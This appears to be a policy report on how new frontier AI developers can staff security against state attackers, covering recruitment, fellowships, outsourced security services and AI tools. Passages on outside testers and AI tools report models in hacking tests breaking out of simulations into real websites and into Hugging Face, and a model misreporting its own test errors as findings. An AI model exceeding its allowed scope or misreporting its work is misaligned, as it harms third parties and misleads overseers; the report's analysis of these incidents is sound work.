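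According to Ynetnews' *IDF's Unit 8200 is Silicon Valley's new talent pool*, veterans of Unit 8200 have founded dozens of security firms, at least five of which trade publicly in the United States and were together worth about $160 billion. SecurityWeek traces the security firm Check Point to two veterans of the unit, and notes that Nir Zuk, who founded its competitor Palo Alto Networks, also served there. Noon Post's *How Israel’s Unit 8200 Is Carving a Path into Silicon Valley* (2026) describes alumni who fund, mentor and hire one another. A new AI developer with no veterans on staff may never hear that a good candidate is looking for work.

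Recruits who have worked for a foreign intelligence service would know first-hand how a state breaks into networks, which RAND counts as relevant experience. Their past work would also make them harder for a new developer to vet.

The US military also trains beginners. The *Cyber Apprenticeship Program*, run by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), combines 12 months of courses, mentoring and practical work. Its 2026 apprentices will go to US Cyber Command and a military personnel-data centre. So many people want to enter the profession that the Pentagon closed applications early after receiving over 15,000 (Graham, 2026), but people who can teach them are scarce. In one apprenticeship plan, the department wanted ten mentors for 20 apprentices.

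### AI security fellowships

Newer programmes are much shorter and more relevant to frontier AI. MATS, a non-profit research organisation, matches fellows with mentors in AI safety and security. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks, and it now runs three fellowships a year. Projects in the SL5 Task Force's stream include testing the physical security of a data centre, building isolated networks and checking hardware suppliers. Applicants need to have led a project already, and the mentors want people who could later run security teams or found organisations. MATS does not say how many fellows the stream takes. If the stream's three mentors each took two fellows per fellowship, it would train 18 people a year.

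Fellows in this stream can learn to build an SL5 data centre, which hardly anyone knows how to do. They may not face an attacker, though, because the data centre is a prototype.

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that includes AI security and accepts people without previous experience. Fellows mainly use public models and outside systems, so they do not learn by defending Anthropic's own network. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, but that figure covers every research area. The *AI Security Fellowship*, a four-month, part-time remote programme, takes only experienced cybersecurity professionals.

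| Programme | Length | Yearly output | Where people go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCorps | Up to 3 years of study, then equal service | Roughly 340 to 480 a year before the 2025 pause | Government; a quarter to the NSA, CIA, FBI or CISA |
| Unit 8200 | 2 to 3 years, often longer | Perhaps 1,250, in all professions | Security firms and start-ups |
| SL5 stream in MATS | 10 weeks | Perhaps 18 | AI laboratories and new security organisations are the likely employers |
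| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025, in all subjects | Over 40% of the first group joined Anthropic |
| AI Security Fellowship | 4 months, part-time | Not published | Participants already work in security |

The programmes that teach AI security are too short to make anyone an experienced defender, and those that provide the experience take years and mostly serve governments. A new developer would do best to hire people who already have that experience and send them to an AI security programme. For example, a former NSA analyst could spend ten weeks learning about the secure enclaves that protect model weights.

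### How Google rebuilt its defences after 2009

In December 2009 Google discovered that attackers in China had broken into its corporate network, stolen intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human-rights activists. The attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's web browser. The same campaign, which the security firm McAfee named Operation Aurora, targeted at least 20 other large companies.

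Google created a permanent group to track government-backed hackers. Over several years, it also rebuilt its internal systems to check the user and the device at each request, instead of trusting computers because they were inside its offices. By early 2017, it required every employee to log in with a physical security key. In 2018, Google said it had no confirmed takeovers of employee accounts through phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password, since it began requiring the keys.

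In 2009, Google had around 20,000 employees and revenue of almost $24 billion. It already employed security specialists, and many of its other engineers had written the software that needed protecting, so it could reassign people who knew the systems. An entrant with 200 employees has far fewer people to reassign.

Google also learned from a real attack, and it could withstand the theft because its business did not depend on any one piece of stolen code. An AI developer that learned the same way might lose its weights in the first attack. Even Google took more than seven years after the intrusion to make security keys compulsory, far longer than a new developer would want to wait.

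### Anthropic's security team, 2022 to 2024

Anthropic is a closer model for a new developer. In 2022 its security team was Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. In February 2024 Ladish, by then outside the company, said the team had a few dozen people and expected to double soon. Jason Clinton, who led it, had worked at Google for many years and had run a reading group to train security engineers.

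If "a few dozen" means 36, the team grew eighteenfold in about two years, doubling roughly every six months. Nobody trains experienced defenders that quickly, so most of the growth must have come from hiring people who already had security skills, then training them to apply those skills to AI.

Clinton could judge candidates and probably knew many of them. Anthropic also had a good reputation among AI researchers, and it had money, since Amazon and Google promised in 2023 to invest up to $6 billion in it between them. A new developer could have money and a good reputation too, but it would now have to compete with Anthropic for the same recruits.

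Anthropic also had time, because it was already a frontier developer in 2024, when Ladish guessed that most AI laboratories were only between SL2 and SL3. An entrant that needed SL4 before it trained its first leading model could not reach the frontier first and improve its security later.

### How fast a team can grow by training

Suppose a company has five experienced defenders. Each trains two people over two years, half of the trainees stay, and none of the original five leave. The company then has ten defenders, which is RAND's minimum for SL4. More generally, a team of N defenders becomes N(1 − d + ks) after each two-year round, where k is the number of trainees per defender, s is the share of trainees who stay, and d is the share of existing defenders who leave.

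| Starting team and assumptions | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five; half of trainees stay, no defenders leave | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Five; half of trainees stay, a fifth of defenders leave each round | 9 | 16 | 29 |
| Five; a quarter of trainees stay, no defenders leave | 7 or 8 | 11 | 17 |
| One; half of trainees stay, no defenders leave | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

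The Pentagon's plan for ten mentors and 20 apprentices supports the assumption that each mentor can train two people. Two years of training is realistic for corporate security engineers, if there are enough real intrusions for everyone to learn from, but it is too short for graduates. The share of trainees who stay is a guess.

Teaching also takes defenders away from their own work. If each trainee needs one day a week of a mentor's time, a defender with two trainees loses 40% of the working week, and five such defenders do the work of three. The company would be weaker for two years before it benefited from the training.

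A company needs at least one experienced defender to train others, and a company that starts with one needs more than six years to reach ten through training. Recruiting ten from outside would take about a year at the rates OpenAI and Nvidia hire. Training is therefore a poor way to get the first few defenders, though it can double a small team and replace people who leave.

### Losing trainees to richer employers

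Every trained defender is useful to other companies, so one employer can pay for the training and another can benefit, which economists call a free-rider problem. The US military already has this problem. ClearanceJobs reports that private employers pay double the salary to hire people the military has trained.

If a mentor earns $500,000 a year and spends a fifth of their time on each trainee, two years of mentoring costs an entrant roughly $200,000 per trainee. If half of the trainees then leave, the entrant has spent $400,000 for each one it keeps. A rival that hires a trainee who leaves avoids the $200,000 expense and the two-year wait, and can use some of the savings to offer a higher salary. Incumbents can outbid entrants more easily than they can outbid each other, so entrants have the least reason to train anyone.

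The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1964 that trainees can pay for such general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. Some engineers would accept lower wages from an entrant to learn from a famous defender on its staff. Entrants can also free-ride by hiring people whom Google or the NSA trained.

Start-ups usually use shares to keep trained staff. Employees typically earn them over four years, so a trainee who leaves after two gives up half. A rival can compensate the trainee for that loss. There is no public data on how well shares keep security staff.

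Governments use service obligations instead. The DoW Cyber Service Academy's *CSA Recruitment Scholar Handbook* (2026) requires longer service from students who receive more years of Pentagon funding. The scheme is small, with 24 students in its summer 2026 placements, according to the Department of War's *DoW CIO’s Cyber Service Academy Welcomes 24 Elite Scholars to Summer Program* (2026). Service obligations seem to keep people for the agreed period, since only 170 of the 4,959 CyberCorps graduates in NSF's calculation, about 3%, had to repay their funding. A new AI developer in California could not easily copy this, because a state law in force since January 2026 bans most contracts that make employees repay training costs if they leave.

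Extra pay for skilled staff is another option, but only if they can rely on it. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* that a new incentive scheme for military cyber staff was about to cut some people's pay. Days before the scheme began, the Pentagon let the military services keep their old payments for another year.

Several companies could share the cost of training, so each would lose less when a trainee left. A new developer with no experienced defenders could send its staff to learn from another company's. But the company that provides the mentors tends to get the best recruits. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* reports that more than 40% of the first group joined Anthropic. Companies will also hesitate to show a competitor's employees how they handle a live intrusion, which is the experience those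 employees most need.

Public funding avoids the free-rider problem, because the government benefits whichever American employer hires the trainee, but it is an expensive way to train people to defend against intelligence services. CyberCorps, a federal scholarship program, had a budget of about $63 million in fiscal 2024, or $132,000 for each of that year's 477 new students. Only a quarter of past graduates went to the four agencies most likely to face state attackers, which works out to roughly $530,000 for each graduate placed there.

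The government could help more directly by attacking the companies itself, with their permission. The NSA's AI Security Center is to set up the partnerships ordered in the June 2026 memorandum, and Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that these could include joint exercises in which teams attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Trainees could then face a state's methods without a foreign state taking the weights, and the company would not have to wait years for a real intrusion. But Horizon, which places technical experts in government, is recruiting experienced people for federal AI security posts, so some potential mentors may leave industry.

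## Buying expertise from managed security services and specialist firms

A new developer that cannot hire or train enough experienced defenders in time can pay to use another company's. A managed security service is an outside firm that runs part of a client's security, such as watching for intruders or removing them. A developer can sign a contract with one in weeks, whereas recruiting ten experienced defenders would take about a year. Buying is therefore most attractive early on, when a developer has raised money but hardly has any security staff.

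### What to buy and what to keep

| Work | Buy or keep | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring office computers, email and cloud accounts | Buy | Office systems are much alike, so one night shift of analysts can watch several clients |
| Incident response (investigating and removing an intruder) | Buy | A company rarely needs it, but then needs many skilled people at once |
| Attack testing | Buy | Outsiders do not share the staff's assumptions about what is secure |
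| Threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) | Buy | A provider learns from many victims, while a single company sees only the attacks on itself |
| Background checks | Buy | Specialist firms already know how to search court, company and employment records in many countries |
| Custody of the weights | Keep | Anyone who can approve a copy can help to steal one |
| Decisions about access | Keep | Only managers inside the company know who is working on what |
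| Architecture | Keep | The designers know every weak point, and the company has to live with their choices for years |
| Insider cases | Keep | Investigators need personnel files and colleagues' trust, and only the employer can suspend someone |

Outside firms can do only part of some of these jobs. A remote analyst cannot monitor the protected network, because the SL5 Standard allows it no outside connections, and RAND's SL4 measures keep third parties out of the protected area. The five monitoring analysts in the 48-person minimum team therefore have to be employees. An outside firm can monitor the ordinary office systems, which that team did not cover. In an insider case, a consultant can copy a suspect's laptop or advise on an interview, but an employee of the company should decide whom to investigate and what to tell colleagues.

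Contractors could fill 16 of the minimum team's 48 posts: ten guards, four people who hunt for unknown flaws and two inspectors. Guards are easy to find, so this would reduce the number of scarce specialists the entrant must recruit by only six. Contractors would be more useful for adding capacity beyond the minimum team, such as a group of incident responders that no small company could justify employing full-time.

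### What is on sale in 2026

Mandiant and CrowdStrike are general providers that work for banks, hospitals and governments as well as technology companies. In 2020, when Mandiant belonged to FireEye, its investigators uncovered the SolarWinds operation after finding the attackers in their own company's network. Google now owns Mandiant and sells its services through Google Cloud. Clients can sign a retainer before any incident, which gives them responders on call day and night, a two-hour response time and pre-negotiated rates. Within two hours a client can usually speak to an analyst by phone, but getting a team on site takes longer. If no incident occurs, the client can spend its prepaid money on training or consulting. According to Google Cloud's *Mandiant incident response services*, Mandiant also monitors clients' computers and networks, uses AI to help hunt for intruders and advises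 on how to contain them.

Google's cheapest retainer costs nothing until the client reports an incident. The client then pays for the hours it uses, at agreed hourly rates and terms. A guaranteed response time costs extra. In January 2026, Google's list prices for threat intelligence ran from $75,000 for the standard subscription to $1.1 million for the fullest one. The standard subscription costs as much as about eight weeks' pay for an experienced defender earning $500,000 a year, and the fullest costs slightly more than a year's pay for two. Google's system for storing and searching activity logs starts at $1.95 per gigabyte. At that price, a developer that recorded a terabyte a day would pay about $700,000 a year.

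CrowdStrike installs detection software on each of a client's computers. Clients can also pay its analysts to watch the alerts and remove intruders, usually at a negotiated price. This protects the laptops and servers through which an attacker might enter an AI developer's network, but the developer must still design the secure enclaves that hold its model weights and vet the people entrusted with them.

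Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, specialises in security for AI developers. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million in funding and annual revenue in the millions, but gives no prices. OpenAI has cited Irregular's evaluations in the safety documents for several models, Google DeepMind researchers have used its platform, and the UK government has worked with it on models' hacking abilities. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report that defined the security levels.

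In much of its work, Irregular gives a model a simulated company to attack and records how far the model gets. A developer can use the results to judge whether criminals could misuse the model, but they don't stop anyone from copying its weights. Irregular's work with Anthropic on confidential inference is closer to what an entrant needs. Confidential inference means running a model inside protected hardware, so that even the computer's operator cannot read the weights or the users' data. Gray Swan, a firm in Pittsburgh, also tests leading models by attacking them before release, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

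None of these firms advertises protection against an SL5 operation. CrowdStrike's long-standing slogan, "We stop breaches", doesn't distinguish intelligence services from less capable attackers. Irregular mentions its staff's expertise in "nation-state cyber security", which describes their background but doesn't guarantee a result. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states' top-priority operations. No one sells SL5 as a service, but with enough money an entrant can buy much of SL3 and some of SL4. It can also rent computers protected by a cloud provider's own security, and may one day be able to rent secure computing built by a government.

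### How far ten clients can share two teams

Sharing can make scarce people go further. Suppose that ten developers each need an incident-response team 10% of the time, and that one developer's need has no bearing on another's. On average, only one team is busy. The chance that no more than two developers need a team at the same moment is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.35 + 0.39 + 0.19 = 0.93.

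Two shared teams are therefore enough about 93% of the time, while ten developers with one team each would employ ten. The table uses an invented cost of $2.5 million a year per team (five people at $500,000 each) and leaves out the provider's profit.

| Shared teams | Share of the time that nobody has to wait | Chance that the last client in the queue finds no team free | Yearly cost per client |
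|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 61% | $250,000 |
| 2 | 93% | 23% | $500,000 |
| 3 | 99% | 5% | $750,000 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1% | $1 million |
| 10 (one each) | 100% | 0% | $2.5 million |

The 93% figure overstates how reliable the service is for a small customer, because other clients may already have the teams when it needs one. If the provider chose at random among the clients in need, each would have about an 8% chance of being left without a team. A client that always came last would have a 23% chance. An entrant with a small contract could well be last, behind a bank or an incumbent that pays the provider far more. Adding a third team would cut the entrant's risk to 5% and still cost less than a third as much as having its own team.

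Sharing also eases the shortage. Three shared teams employ 15 people, 35 fewer than the 50 employed by ten separate teams. For comparison, an estimated 100 to 400 experienced defenders become available each year.

All of this depends on clients needing help at different times, but a state might well attack them together, as in SolarWinds and Operation Aurora. Suppose each developer still needs a team 10% of the time, and only when one state attacks all ten at once. Two teams are then enough 90% of the time, close to the earlier 93%, but only because no developer needs a team in that 90%. During the attack, eight of the ten developers have no team.

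The risk probably lies between these cases. Attackers often reuse tools and internet addresses, so responders who have worked out the attack on one client can tell the other clients what to look for. Each of those clients then needs less than a full team of responders. An entrant should still employ enough staff to cut off the protected network and preserve evidence for several days without help.

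### Objections to relying on a provider

Attackers can reach an organization by compromising its security provider. Fortune (2024) reports that in December 2024, hackers working for the Chinese state compromised BeyondTrust, a security company that served the US Treasury, and used its access to reach Treasury workstations and some unclassified documents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they used a stolen digital key to override the service's protections and also attacked a limited number of BeyondTrust's other customers. The Treasury later sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker it links to China's Ministry of State Security, for his role in the intrusion.

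A provider becomes a more tempting target when several AI developers share it. If ten developers use the same provider, a $10 million SL4 operation against it costs the attacker only $1 million per developer. An entrant cannot remove this risk, but it can help protect its weights by confining the provider to the office network. The Treasury similarly keeps its classified systems on separate networks, which probably helps to explain why the hackers obtained only unclassified documents. An attacker inside the provider could still learn who the custodians are and which alerts the analysts tend to ignore, both of which would help in a later operation.

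Providers also recruit from the same small pool as entrants, and have to match the salaries that Ma reports. If Mandiant hires a former NSA officer, an entrant can't. But a responder who serves ten clients does more good than one who waits for an intrusion at a single company. The provider's staff also get far more practice. If each of ten clients detects a state intrusion every two years, the provider handles five a year, so a trainee there would learn in months what might take an entrant's trainee many years. Sharing staff helps only with work that comes in bursts. Hiring a full-time custodian through a provider doesn't ease the shortage, because that person still serves only one company.

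Some providers belong to competitors. Mandiant is owned by Google, which also owns Google DeepMind. An entrant that calls in Mandiant after an intrusion shows Google employees how its network is laid out, where it stores its weights and perhaps what its researchers were working on at the time. Google has good reason to keep this information from DeepMind, since Mandiant's other clients would leave if they thought it leaked. An entrant may still prefer to use an independent firm for its most sensitive systems and Mandiant for the rest. But an independent firm may also work for the entrant's rivals, as Irregular does. Google does not face the risk that an entrant takes in hiring Mandiant, so its ownership of the firm is a slight barrier to entry in Stigler's sense. The barrier would be larger if AI developers also owned the other good providers.

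Outsiders are also slow to learn how a client's systems work, and misunderstandings can be serious. In May 2026, Irregular, an outside supplier, tested the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The models' instructions described a simulation, but the test computers had live internet access. OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration of the test environment. In one test, the name of the invented target matched a real domain, and models broke into the real website. Constantin (2026) traces all four companies' incidents to the same problem at Irregular. Irregular told the developers in late July, about two months after the tests.

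Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the problem was hard to spot. Clients usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and each assessment involves thousands of simulations. The models went outside the test environment in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and ordinary monitoring software could not distinguish those attacks from the ones the test called for. Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached a client's systems, so this was an accident rather than a theft. But the clients were four of the best-resourced AI developers in the world, and a new developer would have fewer people to check a supplier's work.

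Rehearsals can shorten the learning period. Mandiant's retainer can include tabletop exercises, in which responders and the client's managers talk through a simulated attack. An entrant that holds one soon after signing can find out whether the responders know where its logs are, who can disconnect the network and whom to call outside working hours. It should also assign one of its own engineers to guide the responders, because they cannot learn a training cluster's layout from documents during an attack.

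### Free help from the government

The US government could provide some of these services for free. The White House's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, allows agencies to share threat intelligence with AI companies, test their systems in joint exercises, help protect their data centres and assist with vetting. It also mentions joint research that companies could not do alone.

The memorandum's model is the technical support that agencies give defence contractors. The NSA already offers contractors free services, including unpublished intelligence, scans for weaknesses visible from outside, and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious internet addresses. Access to these services could save an AI developer tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars on similar commercial products. But the filter and scans mostly help with routine security, so they would not replace experienced defenders.

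Joint exercises could be much more useful, because no commercial firm can sell an equivalent. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins, deception of staff and the credentials of a simulated rogue employee. NSPM-11 permits joint tests, subject to available funding, but does not commit the government to anything so ambitious.

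Government help can also depend on politics. The same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat-intelligence sharing. A developer that wanted to restrict military use of its models would be unwise to rely on an agency as its only source of warnings.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives say the help is often one-sided. A common complaint about such arrangements is that companies hand over logs and names and hear little back, partly because of the rules on classified information. An entrant has even less information to trade than an incumbent, because it has seen fewer attacks.

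Agencies also have staffing problems. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, warned that changes in FBI and Homeland Security priorities had weakened the government's ability to detect and disrupt Chinese theft. The later NSPM-11 may reverse some of that decline, but it cannot quickly replace experienced investigators. Free intelligence and testing are worth accepting, but an entrant should still budget for a commercial service that is obliged to respond when called.

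### What to settle in the contract

An entrant should start by listing the systems that the provider may see, making most of that access read-only, and issuing accounts that work only after one of the entrant's own staff switches them on. It should also agree in advance on how to hand over evidence. After its own incidents, Irregular recommends agreeing on this and putting in writing how each test is set up. If both sides had checked a written statement of whether the test computers had internet access, the break-ins of May 2026 might have been prevented.

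The contract should also let the client vet the provider's staff, or at least name the people who may work on its systems. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 a handful of users in a private online chat gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the contractor evaluated Anthropic's models, and the users reportedly got in with this person's credentials. Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. Those users were curious amateurs, but an intelligence service could recruit a contractor's employee in the same position. The client therefore needs the right to reject individuals, and the provider should report within hours when someone with access leaves.

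A contract that promises priority in a crisis needs to state how many responders the provider will send and how quickly. A promise of "best efforts" would allow the provider to send everyone to a larger client. A stronger clause might require two named responders within two hours and four more within a day, even if other clients are under attack, and let the entrant see how many clients share each team. Providers normally offer a partial refund if they miss such a deadline, which would do little to compensate a company for the loss of its weights. An entrant can reduce the risk by signing a retainer with a second provider, since at least one type of retainer costs nothing until the client uses it.

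The provider should also have to disclose its own failures promptly. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its own case about six weeks later. A developer choosing a testing firm in August could not have learned the full extent of the problem from public statements.

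Exit terms matter because an entrant should expect to bring more of the work in-house as it grows. When it leaves a provider, it will want its logs, its investigation reports and the detection rules written for its network, and proof that the provider has deleted its copies and closed every account. It should ask for a few months of overlap with its new staff, and for permission to hire the responders who know its systems best. It should also have the right to leave if the provider is sold. When Google bought Mandiant, clients that had chosen the firm for its independence became Google's customers.

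## Using AI systems in place of scarce security staff

A new developer that cannot hire enough security specialists can give some of their work to AI models. By late 2026, models could do much of the work of reading, writing and testing code. This helps least with the most severe shortage, which is of people who have defended against an intelligence service. Engineers who find software flaws are easier to hire.

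### Finding and fixing software flaws

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Weeks later, researchers at Google's security company Wiz found both flaws independently, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, but said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. An entrant can buy access to such models, but it still needs staff who know where to look for flaws.

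Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, assigned dozens of engineers to a similar effort in June. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 open-source projects in the first week, 37 of them already accepted. In one case, GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to build a test system that repeatedly feeds a program malformed input, a job estimated to take one of the firm's specialists two to three weeks.

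Finding flaws now takes so little effort that most of the work lies in confirming them, judging how serious they are and writing fixes that the software's maintainers will accept. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies the same bottleneck. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without guidance, and that documents describing a project's likely attackers and its severity criteria helped most. Only people who understand the system can write those documents well.

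OpenAI has automated more of this follow-up work on its own systems. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 staff used its latest cybersecurity models on over 100 service areas. Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the service. They marked 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5%. The false-positive rate after this check was 0.81%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all the fixes, and OpenAI had to undo 0.53% of them.

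At those rates, 195 of 1,000 findings would be confirmed as flaws, one or two of them wrongly. At least 435 others would be neither duplicates nor confirmed. Some of those could be real, because a test can fail on a real flaw when the copied service lacks a component.

The 250 people in the sprint would outnumber the entire staff of many entrants, but OpenAI has far more to defend. At the same ratio of about 2.5 people per service area, a developer with ten service areas would need 25 people. Many of them could be ordinary engineers temporarily moved from other work, since OpenAI also drew on its research and product teams.

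Code review is simpler to buy. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a company's code and suggests fixes, and CyberScoop reports that users patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. A similar service, which runs on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, requires a person to approve each fix before it takes effect, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*.

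### Sorting alerts, investigating incidents and testing defences

OpenAI's figures concern flaws in code, and sorting alerts about possible intruders is harder. In a hypothetical example, monitoring software raises 10,000 alerts a day and a model correctly dismisses 99% of the false alarms, leaving an analyst a manageable 100 or so to read. But if the model also dismisses one real alert in ten, an intelligence service that triggers a single alert in a year has a 10% chance of staying hidden. A state attacker can improve its odds by buying the same model and testing which actions it ignores.

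AI models' safeguards can block staff who use them to investigate an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Willison reports that the models included an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. Hugging Face's staff first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff instead used an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. An entrant should have such a model installed before it needs one. The incident also shows that AI agents used for security need supervision, since an agent with wide access can do as much damage as a disloyal employee.

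Models save the most time when they imitate an attacker. In *The WordPress Chain Massacre*, Calif describes using Codex to build a series of linked attacks in under an hour, work that usually takes a skilled person a few weeks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, has an interest in selling protection, but its result fits what happened at Hugging Face. A developer can therefore test its network every week instead of once or twice a year, though it still has to hire people to test whether a stranger can talk their way past reception.

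### Where models fall short of an employee

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October version of the test in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. The models did well at coding and data analysis but worse at work that required judgement.

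The next generation did better, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better human work.

None of Epoch's tasks involved defending a network, so the percentages do not apply to security work, but an AI system doing that work might repeat one of the mistakes. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a finding about those models. An AI system investigating a possible break-in could similarly treat a gap in the activity logs as evidence that nobody had broken in, when an intruder had deleted the records.

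Models also lack much of the knowledge that makes experienced defenders valuable. They learn largely from published text, which leaves out most of the best-resourced state attacks. A model can describe SolarWinds in detail, but its training data probably includes no record of the operations that the NSA or Google kept secret.

### Work that stays with people

A model can help a vetting officer by translating documents, comparing dates on a CV or searching company records. The officer still has to interview the candidate and referees, notice when an answer sounds rehearsed, and decide whether a relative's government job matters. If the company rejects the candidate unfairly, a court will want a person to explain the decision. Someone with authority also has to decide whether to suspend an engineer or shut down a training run that costs millions of dollars, and answer for that decision if it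 is wrong.

Handling foreign pressure on an employee depends even more on personal trust. Another country's security officials might visit a researcher's parents there and suggest that the researcher cooperate. Monitoring software will detect nothing if the researcher has not yet copied a file. The company learns of the threat only if the researcher trusts a colleague enough to report it. That colleague must then protect the researcher's job and decide whether to involve the FBI.

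Physical protection also needs people on site. Software can watch cameras, but it cannot answer an alarm in person or take equipment apart.

In the 48-person minimum team, 27 posts involve guarding, keeping custody of the weights, inspecting equipment, handling insider cases or running the department. AI can do some of the work of the other 21. If a model watched the logs outside working hours and woke an engineer when necessary, two analysts could replace five. If it also halved the work of finding security flaws, two people could replace four. The team would shrink from 48 to 43, but would still need its ten people with experience of state attackers.

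### Unequal access to the strongest models

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Incumbent AI developers can use their own models before release and without the safeguards that customers face, while a new developer has to buy access from them.

Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that limit risky cybersecurity work. Approved applicants can use Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, for more of that work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. One experienced defender's $500,000 salary would buy 12.5 billion output tokens, so approval is likely to be a bigger obstacle than price.

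A newcomer may struggle to get that approval. Project Glasswing, one of Anthropic's access programmes for Mythos models, focuses on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements, according to SecurityWeek. A developer that wants the model because its own security is weak could be rejected for that weakness. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program looks more promising, and it also covers Claude Opus 5.5. On a test that involved rediscovering known flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% without safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2 too, so its customers benefit from the stronger model, though they cannot direct it freely.

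Buying from an incumbent also means sharing information with a competitor. Anthropic normally retains data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which would include any training code an entrant used a model to check. Anthropic plans to let customers store the data themselves. Access can also end suddenly, as it did in June when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 after the export-control order.

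Entrants are at the greatest disadvantage in protecting model weights. Staff working on the isolated network that holds the weights cannot use a model that runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers. An incumbent can install its own best model inside the network, but an entrant without a strong model has to install an open-weight one.

Open-weight models are capable, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that they trail the best closed models by six to seven months on Epoch's cybersecurity index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind that estimate. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading models in October scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The lag seems shorter on general tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight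 Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December.

Only entrants bear this disadvantage, so it is a barrier in Stigler's sense. The barrier is probably small, since a model from six months ago can still read logs and find many flaws. It disappears once the entrant has trained a leading model of its own.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

OpenAI argues that defenders have a head start because they can give agents direct access to their own source code and can use frontier models months before open-weight models of similar strength reach attackers. OpenAI calls this interval the defender's window, and cites the PHP flaws as a case in which researchers found flaws before criminals did. Defenders can also fix flaws quickly once they know about them. The maintainers of aiohttp, a widely used software library, wrote and merged eight fixes within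 hours of a private report from Trail of Bits. An entrant with few older systems to maintain could be just as fast.

Access to source code doesn't help a company whose staff depend on software made by others. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each needed only one click from the victim. RAND's amateur attacker has a total budget of that size, although an amateur might not know how to set up the work. Three security organisations wrote in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers can exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

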